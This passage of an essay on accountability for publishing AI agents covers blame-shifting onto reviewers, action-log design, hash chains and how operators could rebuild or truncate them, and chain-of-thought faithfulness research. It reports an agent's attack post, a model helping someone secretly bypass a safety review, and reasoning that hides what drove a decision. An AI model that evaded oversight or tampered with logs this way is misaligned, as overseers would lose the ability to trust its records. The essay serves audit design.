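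Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, someone who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported the accident as human error. But no instrument showed the operators the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

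*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug combination, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch it. The invented company with 200 posts a day could easily shift blame in the same way, by giving a junior employee the whole queue, expecting them to do ten hours of reading in an eight-hour day, and pointing to their approval whenever someone complained.

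One reply is to keep the reviewer but give them real power. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that an accountable person needs both discretion and a fear of the consequences of getting it wrong, and that people in a moral crumple zone have the fear without the discretion. To have discretion, someone reviewing an agent's posts would need enough time, access to the sources, and the ability to refuse a post or pause the agent without being punished for the delay. An employer who can't show that the reviewer had these has a weak claim that the reviewer was responsible.

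Another option is to hold someone besides the reviewer responsible too. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the humans who configure the agent, and would make firms liable without proof of fault. "Entirely" seems too strong if a reviewer knowingly approves a lie, but the reviewer's responsibility should add to the operator's rather than replace it.

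Green proposes moving the scrutiny earlier. Before using an algorithm, agencies would have to justify in writing why they need it, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. Requiring public approval for every blog would be impractical, but an operator could adopt the evidence requirement. For example, a company could test its reviewers with planted errors to learn what share they catch before relying on them.

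The scapegoat objection is much weaker when the approver is someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who set the agent up and could stop it at any time, because the person blamed is the one who had control. The trade-off is that someone who reviews their own agent's work has a stake in it and may be too lenient, while an independent reviewer is more likely to be an employee with little say over the agent.

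### The Ars Technica retraction

The retracted Ars Technica article that misquoted Shambaugh appeared on 13 February 2026 under the bylines of Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* includes one of the quotations, two sentences about how hard it will become to trace human intent in machine output. Neither sentence was in the blog post that the Ars Technica article cited.

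Edwards said publicly that he was ill in bed with a fever when he tried to pull exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), he first used an experimental AI tool, which refused because the post discussed harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and did not check it against the original. He said that he and Orland had written the article itself.

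Having a human author therefore did not keep the false quotations out of the article. A simple search of Shambaugh's post for the quotations would have exposed them, and software could run that search on every quotation before an editor sees the draft. The New York Times made the same mistake when it presented an AI-generated summary as a quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such errors (Tobitt, 2026).

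Because the article had human authors, there was somebody to answer for the error. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and by 15 February its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, had apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) calls the episode "a serious failure of our standards". Edwards took "full responsibility" the same day and said that Orland had played no part in the error, according to Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. By the end of the month Edwards had lost his job.

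Shambaugh got a retraction, an explanation and an apology from named people at Ars Technica within two days, while MJ Rathbun's operator took six days to give an anonymous account. Ars Technica responded without anyone outside needing to see a log of the ChatGPT session, because the bylines showed whom to ask and the publisher had a reputation to protect. It is debatable whether Edwards, who was feverish, should bear so much of the blame when the newsroom published his quotations unchecked. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, he could have checked the original text with a click.

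### Matplotlib's rule

Matplotlib's rule that a human must stand behind each contribution, which Shambaugh applied to MJ Rathbun, has become stricter. An earlier version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* told people to "be wary" of posting AI output as comments and to make sure they understood any code they had written with AI help. By late February 2026, the policy strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Golin (2026) copied that wording almost exactly in a proposal for NuttX, another open-source project. One NuttX contributor found the ban too strict and argued that automated submission was a natural next step for people who already used AI to describe their changes. Golin replied that this would leave no human in the loop.

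Matplotlib's current guide makes each contribution "the responsibility of the contributor" and bars agents from opening requests or commenting. Matplotlib also asks contributors to say whether and how they used AI, and closes AI-generated submissions for issues reserved for newcomers. Other projects have similar rules. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a widely used web development tool, requires contributors to read all AI-generated text before asking others to review it, and holds them "fully accountable" for it.

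These rules require more than clicking a button to approve. Shambaugh notes that Matplotlib's contributors must be able to demonstrate that they understand the code. A maintainer can test this by asking a question, which someone who approved the code without reading it will struggle to answer. A publisher could similarly ask its reviewers what evidence supports a post's main accusation.

Enforcing the rule is harder because an agent can submit code under an account that looks human, leaving the maintainers to work out that no human is behind it. The rule also applies only within the project. It gave Shambaugh grounds to close MJ Rathbun's request, but the attack appeared on the agent's blog, where only the operator could have required approval.

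## What an action log must record

An approval record covers one moment in the making of a post. If the post turns out to be false, an investigator also needs to know what started the agent, what it had read and where the false claim came from. This information has to come from the action log, which the software writes while the agent runs.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly record an agent's inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer record its permissions or reasoning. Inputs and outputs already pass through the software, but a developer has to choose to record the permission behind an action. That permission matters a great deal when a post is harmful, because it shows whether anybody allowed the agent to publish.

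### A worked log

In an invented example, Priya Nair edits a newsletter called the Millbrook Letter and runs an agent that writes its weekly post about the town council. One Monday the agent publishes the headline "Tom Hale took £4,000 from paving firm". Hale is a councillor, and the claim is false. The council's register of gifts correctly shows that the firm gave the money to a food bank he chairs.

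The table shows the log of that run. Beside each entry is the question that nobody could answer from the log without that entry.

| Field | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monday 06:00, weekly job that Nair created on 2 March | Did a person or a timer start this run? |
| Instructions in force | Full text of version 14, including "name names", "headlines under nine words" and "no post about a named person without approval" | What had Nair told the agent to do, and which rules applied that morning? |
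| Model and version | Provider, model name and dated release | Which model wrote the headline, and would it do so again? |
| Sources read | 06:02, the register of gifts, with a saved copy | Did the agent distort a correct source or repeat a wrong one? |
| Drafts | 06:04, "Paving firm gave £4,000 to food bank chaired by Tom Hale"; 06:05, "Tom Hale took £4,000 from paving firm" | At which step did the claim become false? |
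| Approval | Required: yes. Requested: no. Approver: none | Did anybody approve this text? |
| Tool call | 06:06, "publish post", with the full text | What exactly did the agent send? |
| Account used | A blog login that only this agent holds | Whose access did the agent use? |
| Result | 06:06, success, with the address of the new page | Did this run produce the page Hale is complaining about? |

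Together, the entries show how the error happened. The timer started the run, and the agent read an accurate source. The agent's first headline was true, but at eleven words it was over the limit, and the agent made it false by shortening it. The software then published the shortened headline without asking Nair for approval, although her instructions required it.

Without the drafts, an investigator could see that the register was correct and the headline was false, but could not tell whether the agent misread the register or introduced the error while shortening the text. Nair would not know whether removing the word limit would help prevent similar errors.

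The log needs the full text of the instructions because Nair or the agent might edit the file later. If she added the approval rule only after Hale complained, a log that only pointed to the current file would make it look as if the rule had applied all along. The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, avoids this problem by naming the policy version that authorised each call. The log also needs a saved copy of the source, since the council may change the page.

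If nobody approved an action, the approval entry must record that explicitly. If the software leaves the field empty, readers can't tell whether there was no approval or the software failed to record one. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of every phase of a run.

Deleting a log entry does less damage if someone else holds the same information. The blog's host will probably have its own record of the account, the time and the text, and the model provider may have the instructions and drafts. But the approval entry probably exists only in Nair's own system, so outsiders are least able to check the field that matters most to her responsibility.

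In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose eight groups of fields that record much of the same information. Two of their fields would improve Nair's log. One is the wording of the approval request, which would show whether an approver saw the headline or only a summary. The other is the version of the agent program and of each skill it loaded, since a skill's author can change it overnight. They also tested, on artificial data, whether a log with fixed fields is easier to search than plain text. When they searched for the automatic checks on an action, every result from the fixed fields was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from a text search.

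*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee that every event will reach the log. What the log captures depends largely on where the recorder sits. A recorder inside Nair's agent program would have access to the instructions but might miss a post that the agent published by running a script, while one on the network connection could catch the post but might not capture the instructions behind it. Wang and colleagues found that few systems combine the two.

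In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. Code dealing with human approval appeared in 17 of its 200 files, and only one of those 17 was in the module meant for it. With approval handled in so many places, a developer could easily record it for one way of publishing and forget to record it for another.

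### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions:

1. **Action recoverability.** An auditor can reconstruct each relevant action. An entry showing only that the agent called "publish post", without the text, does not meet this condition.
2. **Lifecycle coverage.** The record includes what happened around the action, such as refusals, retries and approvals.
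3. **Policy checkability.** The record contains enough to decide whether the agent broke a stated rule.
4. **Responsibility attribution.** An auditor can follow the chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task.
5. **Evidence integrity.** An auditor has grounds to believe that nobody has altered the record.

Each condition supplies one part of the audit's verdict, which the paper gives as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). In Hale's case, the action s is the publication of the post. The context c is a scheduled run with two drafts and no request for approval. The finding ν, which can be "comply" or "violate", is "violate". The chain of responsibility r runs from the publishing tool to the agent and then to Nair, who scheduled the job. σ describes the protection against tampering, and there is none if the log is an ordinary file on Nair's computer.

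An action log must record failed attempts to publish, because they can change the verdict on what the agent published. If a filter blocked a headline and the agent reworded it until it passed, a log without the failed attempts would make the publication look routine.

An audit cannot always reach a finding. Nian and colleagues use the symbol ⊥ for a rule that is undecidable from the record. They prove that the result is ⊥ if any field the rule requires is missing from every log entry that could bear on the rule. This follows from the definition, because deciding the rule takes all of its required fields, however many entries the log has. They call this "not a deep result", but a developer can use it to decide, before the agent runs, which fields to log.

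Nair's rule was "no post about a named person without approval". Checking it requires at least:

- the published text, to see whether it names anyone
- the approval decision
- a link between the approval and that exact text
- the times of approval and publication

If the log had shown an approval that morning but not the link, a reader still couldn't tell whether Nair had approved the accurate headline, the false one, or an unrelated post. Without the times, an approval she added after Hale complained would look the same as one she gave beforehand.

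The proposition is slightly too strong for this rule. A post that names nobody complies whether or not an approval record exists, so its compliance can be checked from its text alone. The fields a log needs depend on the case, and a developer has to plan for the most demanding one.

Nian and colleagues cover only rules that a machine can check. Software can't always tell whether a post is about a particular person, so the operator would have to log a filter's estimate. The audit would then test whether the agent obeyed the filter, and a post that the filter missed would count as compliant.

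Even a correct finding shows only whether the post complied with the rule, not whether it was true. If Nair had approved the false headline, the finding would be "comply", and Hale would be no better off.

### Security findings and the cost of recording

Nian and colleagues also argue that current agent software does not meet these conditions. They cite a source-code scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

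The scanner's 617 findings in the six projects are a proxy, as the paper acknowledges, and do not measure logging. The paper reasons that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a program can have insecure tools and thorough logs, or the reverse. The count may also be inflated. A later version of the same scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plugins. Of the 617 findings in the six projects, 134 were in the highest confidence tier.

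Aegis is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and records the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so an operator would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

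The 8.3 milliseconds do not include the minutes a person needs to read a held post. The researchers built both the scanner and Aegis, and have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Still, the result makes speed a poor excuse for not logging. They admit that attribution is a weak point, because Aegis records the component that made a call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

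### Several agents, several companies

The missing chain becomes a serious problem when agents pass work to one another. Suppose Nair's agent had asked a research company's agent for a summary instead of reading the register itself, and been told "Hale got £4,000 from a paving firm". Nair could not see what the research agent had read, the research company could not see what the newsletter did with the answer, and Hale would have neither log.

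*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, separates finding the agent that caused an outcome from finding the person or organisation that authorised it. The search for the agent can fail because the records are incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to pick out of complete records, or because no step was decisive. In the last case, one agent might shorten "gave to the food bank that Hale chairs" to "gave to Hale's food bank", a second might shorten that to "gave to Hale", and a third might write "Hale took". Better logs would show all three changes but not which agent was to blame.

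The search for whoever authorised the agent can fail when several people share a login, or when an agent serves many users and the log does not show who requested each task. A single company can fix both by giving each agent its own account and recording the requester every time. (An account name still has to lead to a real person, which is a separate problem.)

Different companies' logs need something in common so that an investigator can match them. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, an action that one agent performs for another carries the requesting agent's identity, the limits of its authority and a hash of the original request's log entry. An investigator can use the hash like a reference number to find the corresponding entry in the other company's log.

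*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that a company log each agent request it receives and allows. The entry records the requesting agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details sent to the tool. Recording only a hash keeps confidential text out of the log, but an investigator can't recover the text from the hash. Someone else has to supply the text, which the investigator can then check against the hash.

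*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends designing audit trails to work with partial information, since no single organisation controls a model's whole development. That is sensible, but Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict when none has the complete record. A company's signature on its part of the record would not settle a disagreement either, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it shows only that the company committed to the entry's accuracy and doesn't prove that the action took place.

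### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a log can include this "chain of thought". In Hale's case it might contain a line such as "the shorter headline keeps the meaning", but that would be weak evidence of why the model made the error.

One common test is to plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model reports using it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which models reported using a hint in well under 20% of cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers reordered the answer options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that option and justified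 it without mentioning the order.

An agent can also reach a conclusion that its written steps do not support. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. It gave almost the same final answer as before, so in that case the written premise had little effect on the answer.

Other experiments show that written reasoning can affect what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models that had to work out whether a file was locked before moving it. When they used their own reasoning, the models never moved a locked file. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for an unlocked file, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104.

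In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) used simulated poker to check separately whether agents' decisions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions matched those decisions. Actions contradicted stated decisions in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But the decisions did not always follow from the reasoning. In about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, the model estimated the inputs correctly and then contradicted a rule it had just restated.

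Differences between the tasks may explain why these results differ. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model needs some reasoning to keep track of a lock, but it can shorten a headline without writing any. Written reasoning about a blog post may therefore be among the less reliable kinds, although none of these experiments tested that.

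The model's reasoning can still be worth keeping. Reid and colleagues consider it one of the best available tools for understanding the context of an agent's decision. If the model wrote "this may be defamatory" just before publishing, that would show that a monitor could have caught the post. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for a similar pattern, in which a model mentions a risk and then makes a forbidden tool call anyway, but this works only with models that expose their reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves reasoning out because it varies between models, may contain private or proprietary material, and may be barred from logs by the provider's contract. Some tools reconstruct an agent's probable reasoning afterwards from its inputs and outputs, and a log should label these reconstructions as inferences.

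A better way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the model again. Someone could do this with MJ Rathbun's instruction file if they knew which model the agent used. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". An investigation costs roughly one or two dollars. To test the word limit in Nair's instructions, someone could generate 30 headlines with the limit and 30 without it, then count the false ones in each set.

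This method shows what tends to produce the error, which may not be what produced it on that Monday. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of their system's explanations are probably partly wrong. The method requires the exact instructions, the source and the model version.

### What detailed logs cost in privacy

A log this detailed also contains information about people. Nair's would include saved pages about every councillor the agent had looked up, and drafts containing accusations the agent never published. Anyone who broke into the log could read or leak them.

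Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. They do not work out a solution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive details, encrypting selected fields, restricting who can use the log and for what purpose, and managing how long to keep the log. It adds that logs from several agents need more detailed rules when investigators must reconstruct events across organisations.

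Redaction conflicts with the proposition about missing fields. If the software removes every name from Nair's log, nobody can use the log to check a rule about named people. Nair could encrypt the post's text but keep a visible mark showing that the post named someone.

*Agent Flight Recorder* takes this approach further by keeping hashes and basic details, such as the tool and the time, in the main log and storing the full content elsewhere in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. But the operator holds the keys, so this depends on the operator's cooperation. If a court forced the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch of events, the auditor could read everything in the batch, including material about people uninvolved in the dispute.

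Deciding how long to keep the log is also difficult. Deleting it after a month would protect the other councillors, but would hurt Hale if he discovered the post a year later. Nair could delete the records of most runs early, but keep the records of any run that led to a post naming a person until some time after the post is taken down.

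## Records that the operator can alter, delete or never keep

Priya Nair decides how long to keep her agent's log, and she is the person it is most likely to incriminate. If it holds a message telling the agent to go after Hale, she has a reason to rewrite the message, delete the log or claim that she never kept one. MJ Rathbun's operator, who reportedly deleted the agent's machine, was in the same position.

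Agent software rarely protects its records from the operator. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them only the program that runs the agent wrote the record. The researchers also altered some records and had AI models and a panel of people read them. Readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best of them noticed only half of the alterations. An investigator may therefore get a clear explanation of the harm from a log without realizing that somebody has changed it.

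### Hash chains

A hash chain makes some of these changes visible. Each entry in the log stores the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it, and the software includes that stored value when it computes the entry's own fingerprint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a small open-source program that works this way. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Writing H for the hash function, the fingerprints of three entries are:

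h₁ = H(entry 1, GENESIS)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose that Nair had sent her agent a message on the morning of the false headline. Part of the log might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to three characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:02, agent reads the register of gifts | GENESIS | a41 |
| 2 | 06:05, message from Nair: "make Hale look corrupt" | a41 | 7c9 |
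| 3 | 06:06, agent publishes the post | 7c9 | e02 |

After Hale complains, Nair changes the message in entry 2 to "double-check the figures". The new text produces the fingerprint 5d3. If she leaves 7c9 in place, entry 2 no longer matches its own fingerprint. If she replaces it with 5d3, entry 3 still points to 7c9, so the link between the entries breaks. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start will find the mismatch either way.

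But Nair has at least three ways to avoid this:

- **Rebuild the chain.** She puts 5d3 into entry 3 as well and recomputes that entry's fingerprint. Every link now matches, and a computer can do the same for thousands of later entries in moments.
- **Cut off the end.** She deletes entries 2 and 3, which leaves a valid chain of one entry.
- **Never log the message.** She sends it through a channel that the software does not record, or switches logging off for the morning.

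Replaying the chain shows whether anyone has cut the log short only if the auditor knows from another source how long the log should be. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests that replaying the chain is enough, but *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-assisted genome design, points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. BioFirewall's own log has this weakness, because one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. Under that arrangement, the chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by intruders with limited access, but not tampering by the administrator.

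### Signatures and outside deposits

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check. If Nair signs her log, a stranger cannot forge entries in it, and she cannot easily disown a version she has already handed over. But she has the key, so she can still rebuild the chain and sign it again.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained or signed. They rank signed records highest because an outsider can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking seems too generous when the operator holds the signing key. A plain log on a server that the operator cannot change would be better evidence against the operator than a signed log on the operator's laptop.

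The usual remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with an outsider. If Nair's software had sent "e02, three entries" to an outsider at 06:07, a rebuilt chain would end in a different fingerprint and a shortened one would have too few entries. The outsider never sees the log, so the deposit reveals nothing about Hale. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places for such deposits, including timestamping services, public append-only registers and blockchains. It also warns that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator.

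Methods for checking a log without trusting its keeper are older than AI agents. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assumed that the party keeping the log was untrustworthy. They had auditors repeatedly challenge it to prove that particular events were still in the log and that the current log was consistent with what the auditors had seen before.

A deposit protects the log only as it stood when the software made that deposit. If Nair's software makes one each midnight, she has nearly 18 hours after the post to rewrite the morning's entries. She could also keep two versions of the log, deposit fingerprints of both and later produce the one that favors her, unless the register allows only one chain per agent. If she deletes the log, the deposit proves that a log with three entries existed, but not what was in it.

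None of these techniques can show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails A and B, and a person has approved both. In the other, it also sends email C without approval and leaves C out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, including every signature and deposited fingerprint. If an auditor reads only the log, they must give the same answer in both cases about whether a person approved every email. "Yes" would be wrong in the second history and "no" in the first, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

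Zhao's proof assumes that the operator may leave entries out but never invents them. That assumption may not hold for Nair, who could have the software record "message from Nair: check every figure" at 06:05 without sending the message. The chain, the signature and the deposit would then preserve the false entry unchanged.

### A second writer

An auditor needs a record that somebody else wrote to find what is missing from a log. Zhao constructed an example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments for March. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A blog's records would be just as ambiguous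 if Nair and her agent shared a login.

Zhao cites a test from *Hearsay* in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' logs. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a second log kept outside that software flagged all 28. An outside log helps only with the events it covers. A blog host's record would expose a post missing from the agent's log, but not a missing message from Nair to her agent.

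Disproving a claim such as "I approve every post" takes much less evidence than supporting it. One unapproved post is enough to disprove it, provided the record of approvals is complete and outside the operator's control. To support it, the operator needs an independent record of every post and a matching approval for each. This difference favours someone like Hale, who is concerned with only one post.

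Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent uses should become the second writers. Under his protocol, Sello, a blogging platform that received a post from an agent would:

1. carry out the request
2. write a receipt with the time, the result and fingerprints of what the agent sent and received
3. encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it
4. sign it with the platform's own key
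5. publish it in a public register

Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the platform's signature. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, excluding the time to send it to a public register.

Figuera acknowledges that an agent that contacts no participating service leaves no receipts, that a service can collude with the operator, and that no services had adopted the protocol when he wrote. Sello protects owners whose agents run on somebody else's computers, so only the owner can decrypt the receipts. When the owner is also the suspect, someone in Hale's position depends on the suspect's key, and Figuera notes that losing that key makes all past receipts permanently unreadable. For disputes over publication, the receipts would need a second key that a court or a trusted third party could use.

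### Who else already holds evidence

Even without special receipts, an agent that publishes online leaves records with several companies. The retention periods below are typical but vary by company, contract and country.

| Holder | What its records can show | How long it usually keeps them | How a harmed person or court can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's instructions and messages as the model received them, and the text the model returned | Often 30 days or less for requests from developers' software, longer if flagged as abuse, and not at all under some contracts | A court order or subpoena, or an order making the operator request the data |
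| Host | The post, its time and edits, the account, and the network addresses behind logins | Posts and account details usually while the account exists, login records often for weeks or months | Anyone can save the public page; the rest usually takes a subpoena or court order |
| Server company | Who rented the machine, when it ran, and its disk if a copy survives | Billing records for years, but a deleted disk often for only days or weeks | A subpoena or court order, quickly if the disk matters |
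| Payment firm | Who paid which company and when, but nothing about what the agent did | Commonly five years or more, partly because of money-laundering rules | A subpoena or court order, once somebody knows which payment to ask about |

The most revealing records tend to disappear first. Years later, a payment firm may still be able to name the person who paid for an agent, but only the model provider is likely to have a copy of that person's instructions to the agent that is outside the person's control. If the attack on Shambaugh was generated on 11 February by a model whose provider keeps records for at most 30 days, the provider's copy would have been deleted by around 13 March.

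A harmed person should save the page and immediately write to whoever probably holds the records, asking them to keep them. Such a letter usually does not bind a company outside the dispute. In the United States, police can require many online services to preserve records for 90 days while seeking a warrant or order, but a private claimant cannot use that power.

The US Stored Communications Act is another obstacle because it generally stops online services from giving the contents of private communications to a private litigant, even one with a subpoena. The services may still hand over account details and login records. It is less clear how the act applies to prompts sent to a model. A claimant who has already sued the operator can avoid the question by asking the court to order the operator to obtain and produce the data.

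Switching between model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, spreads the best evidence across companies. One might have the agent's research, another the first draft and a third the final text. The published post does not show which model wrote it, so Hale would have to approach each likely provider, probably with a separate legal request, while their copies expire. If the operator bought access through a reseller, the provider's records might name only the reseller.

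If Nair runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on her own computer, Hale has no model provider to ask for records. The host has the post and the login record, and a payment firm may have a record of the payment for the web address, so Hale might learn who ran the agent but not what Nair told it. People have good reasons to run models this way, including privacy and cost, so the choice alone is poor evidence that someone wanted to hide.

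### Identifying an agent from its text

If the logs are gone, the text itself may carry some information about which agent wrote it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which puts a hidden statistical signal into text as an agent generates it. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a score and sampling from the likely ones.
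2. Each agent has its own key. The software uses the key and the preceding text to raise some scores slightly and lower others.
3. No single word gives the agent away, but over a long passage its choices lean towards the pattern that its key produces.
4. An auditor with a register of all the keys slides a window of 64 tokens along the text and measures how well each agent's pattern fits.
5. Where the best-fitting agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary between one agent's writing and another's.

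In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models that attributed the text by reading it got less than 33% right. Existing watermarking methods, given a separate key for each agent, got 74.4% to 84.2% right, so much of the benefit comes from using any watermark.

The researchers also ran a harder test, in which an AI evaluator had to name the agent responsible for a failed task. With the agents' names removed from the transcripts, it was right in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases using the hidden signals and in 0% to 4.17% without them. These percentages can't be compared directly with the token scores, because identifying who wrote a passage is a different task from deciding whose mistake caused a failure. Even with the names left in, the evaluator using marked transcripts was right only 33% to 54% of the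 time. The near-zero baseline is weaker evidence against unmarked transcripts than it appears, because the researchers had renamed every agent "Agent", which left the evaluator few clues.

The signal survives some ordinary editing. Translating the text into French and back reduced token accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, and going through Chinese reduced it by about five. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery. Short texts are also a problem. The false headline about Hale has about a dozen tokens, far fewer than the 64 in the auditor's window.

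More importantly, a match identifies an agent's key, not a person. To trace the key to a person, somebody must have recorded who ran the agent with it, and the agent must have used the marking software before anyone knew there would be a dispute. An operator who rents a model usually cannot adjust its token scores as the method requires, so the model provider would also have to cooperate. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to join the scheme voluntarily. The method seems more useful to a company whose agents write reports together and that later wants to know which agent introduced an error.

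### Legal answers to missing records

In a civil case, claimants normally have to prove the facts they rely on. If Hale must prove what Nair told her agent, and Nair has lost or deleted the only log, the missing evidence counts against Hale. The law can respond by requiring people to keep records, letting courts draw conclusions from missing ones, or making the operator prove what happened.

**Duties to preserve evidence.** In US federal courts, a person who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. The case for this duty is that it places little burden on people and applies only when there is a reason for it. Nair could routinely delete most of her logs but would have to stop once Hale's lawyer wrote to her. However, the duty does not protect records deleted before it starts, and it does not require anyone to create a log. It can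 also be unclear when the duty starts. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the history of MJ Rathbun's instruction file before the deletion notice appeared, but the operator could argue that a request for records does not make a lawsuit foreseeable.

An order to preserve records can also affect people outside the dispute. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. The obligation lasted until September. A court that wants evidence about one agent should limit its order to that agent's account and a few days around the post.

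A duty to keep logs from the start would address operators who never keep any. Kunjar Bhaduri, who has built a tamper-evident log for agents, argued for one in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*. Aviation requires flight recorders, he wrote, because "careful intentions do not survive an investigation." The comparison is fair for a company that publishes hundreds of posts a day, but weaker for a hobbyist, who may not know about the duty and whom no regulator inspects. Compulsory logs would also gather a great deal of personal data about people who never complain. The EU's AI Act will begin requiring high-risk systems to support automatic logging in December 2027. But an agent that writes a blog may not count as high-risk, and Zhao notes that the Act's logging article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

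A court draws an **adverse inference** when it assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party who lost or withheld it. This stops people from profiting by destroying evidence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to presume they were the finest stones that would fit the setting.

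People also lose records innocently. In one of Zhao's examples, an approval record is missing because the server's log disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao treats the approval as undecidable, since it may have been given even though the record is missing, and reports the lost log as a separate failure. US federal courts take a similar precaution under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. They may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. For lesser fault, they can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case, but only if nobody can restore or replace the information.

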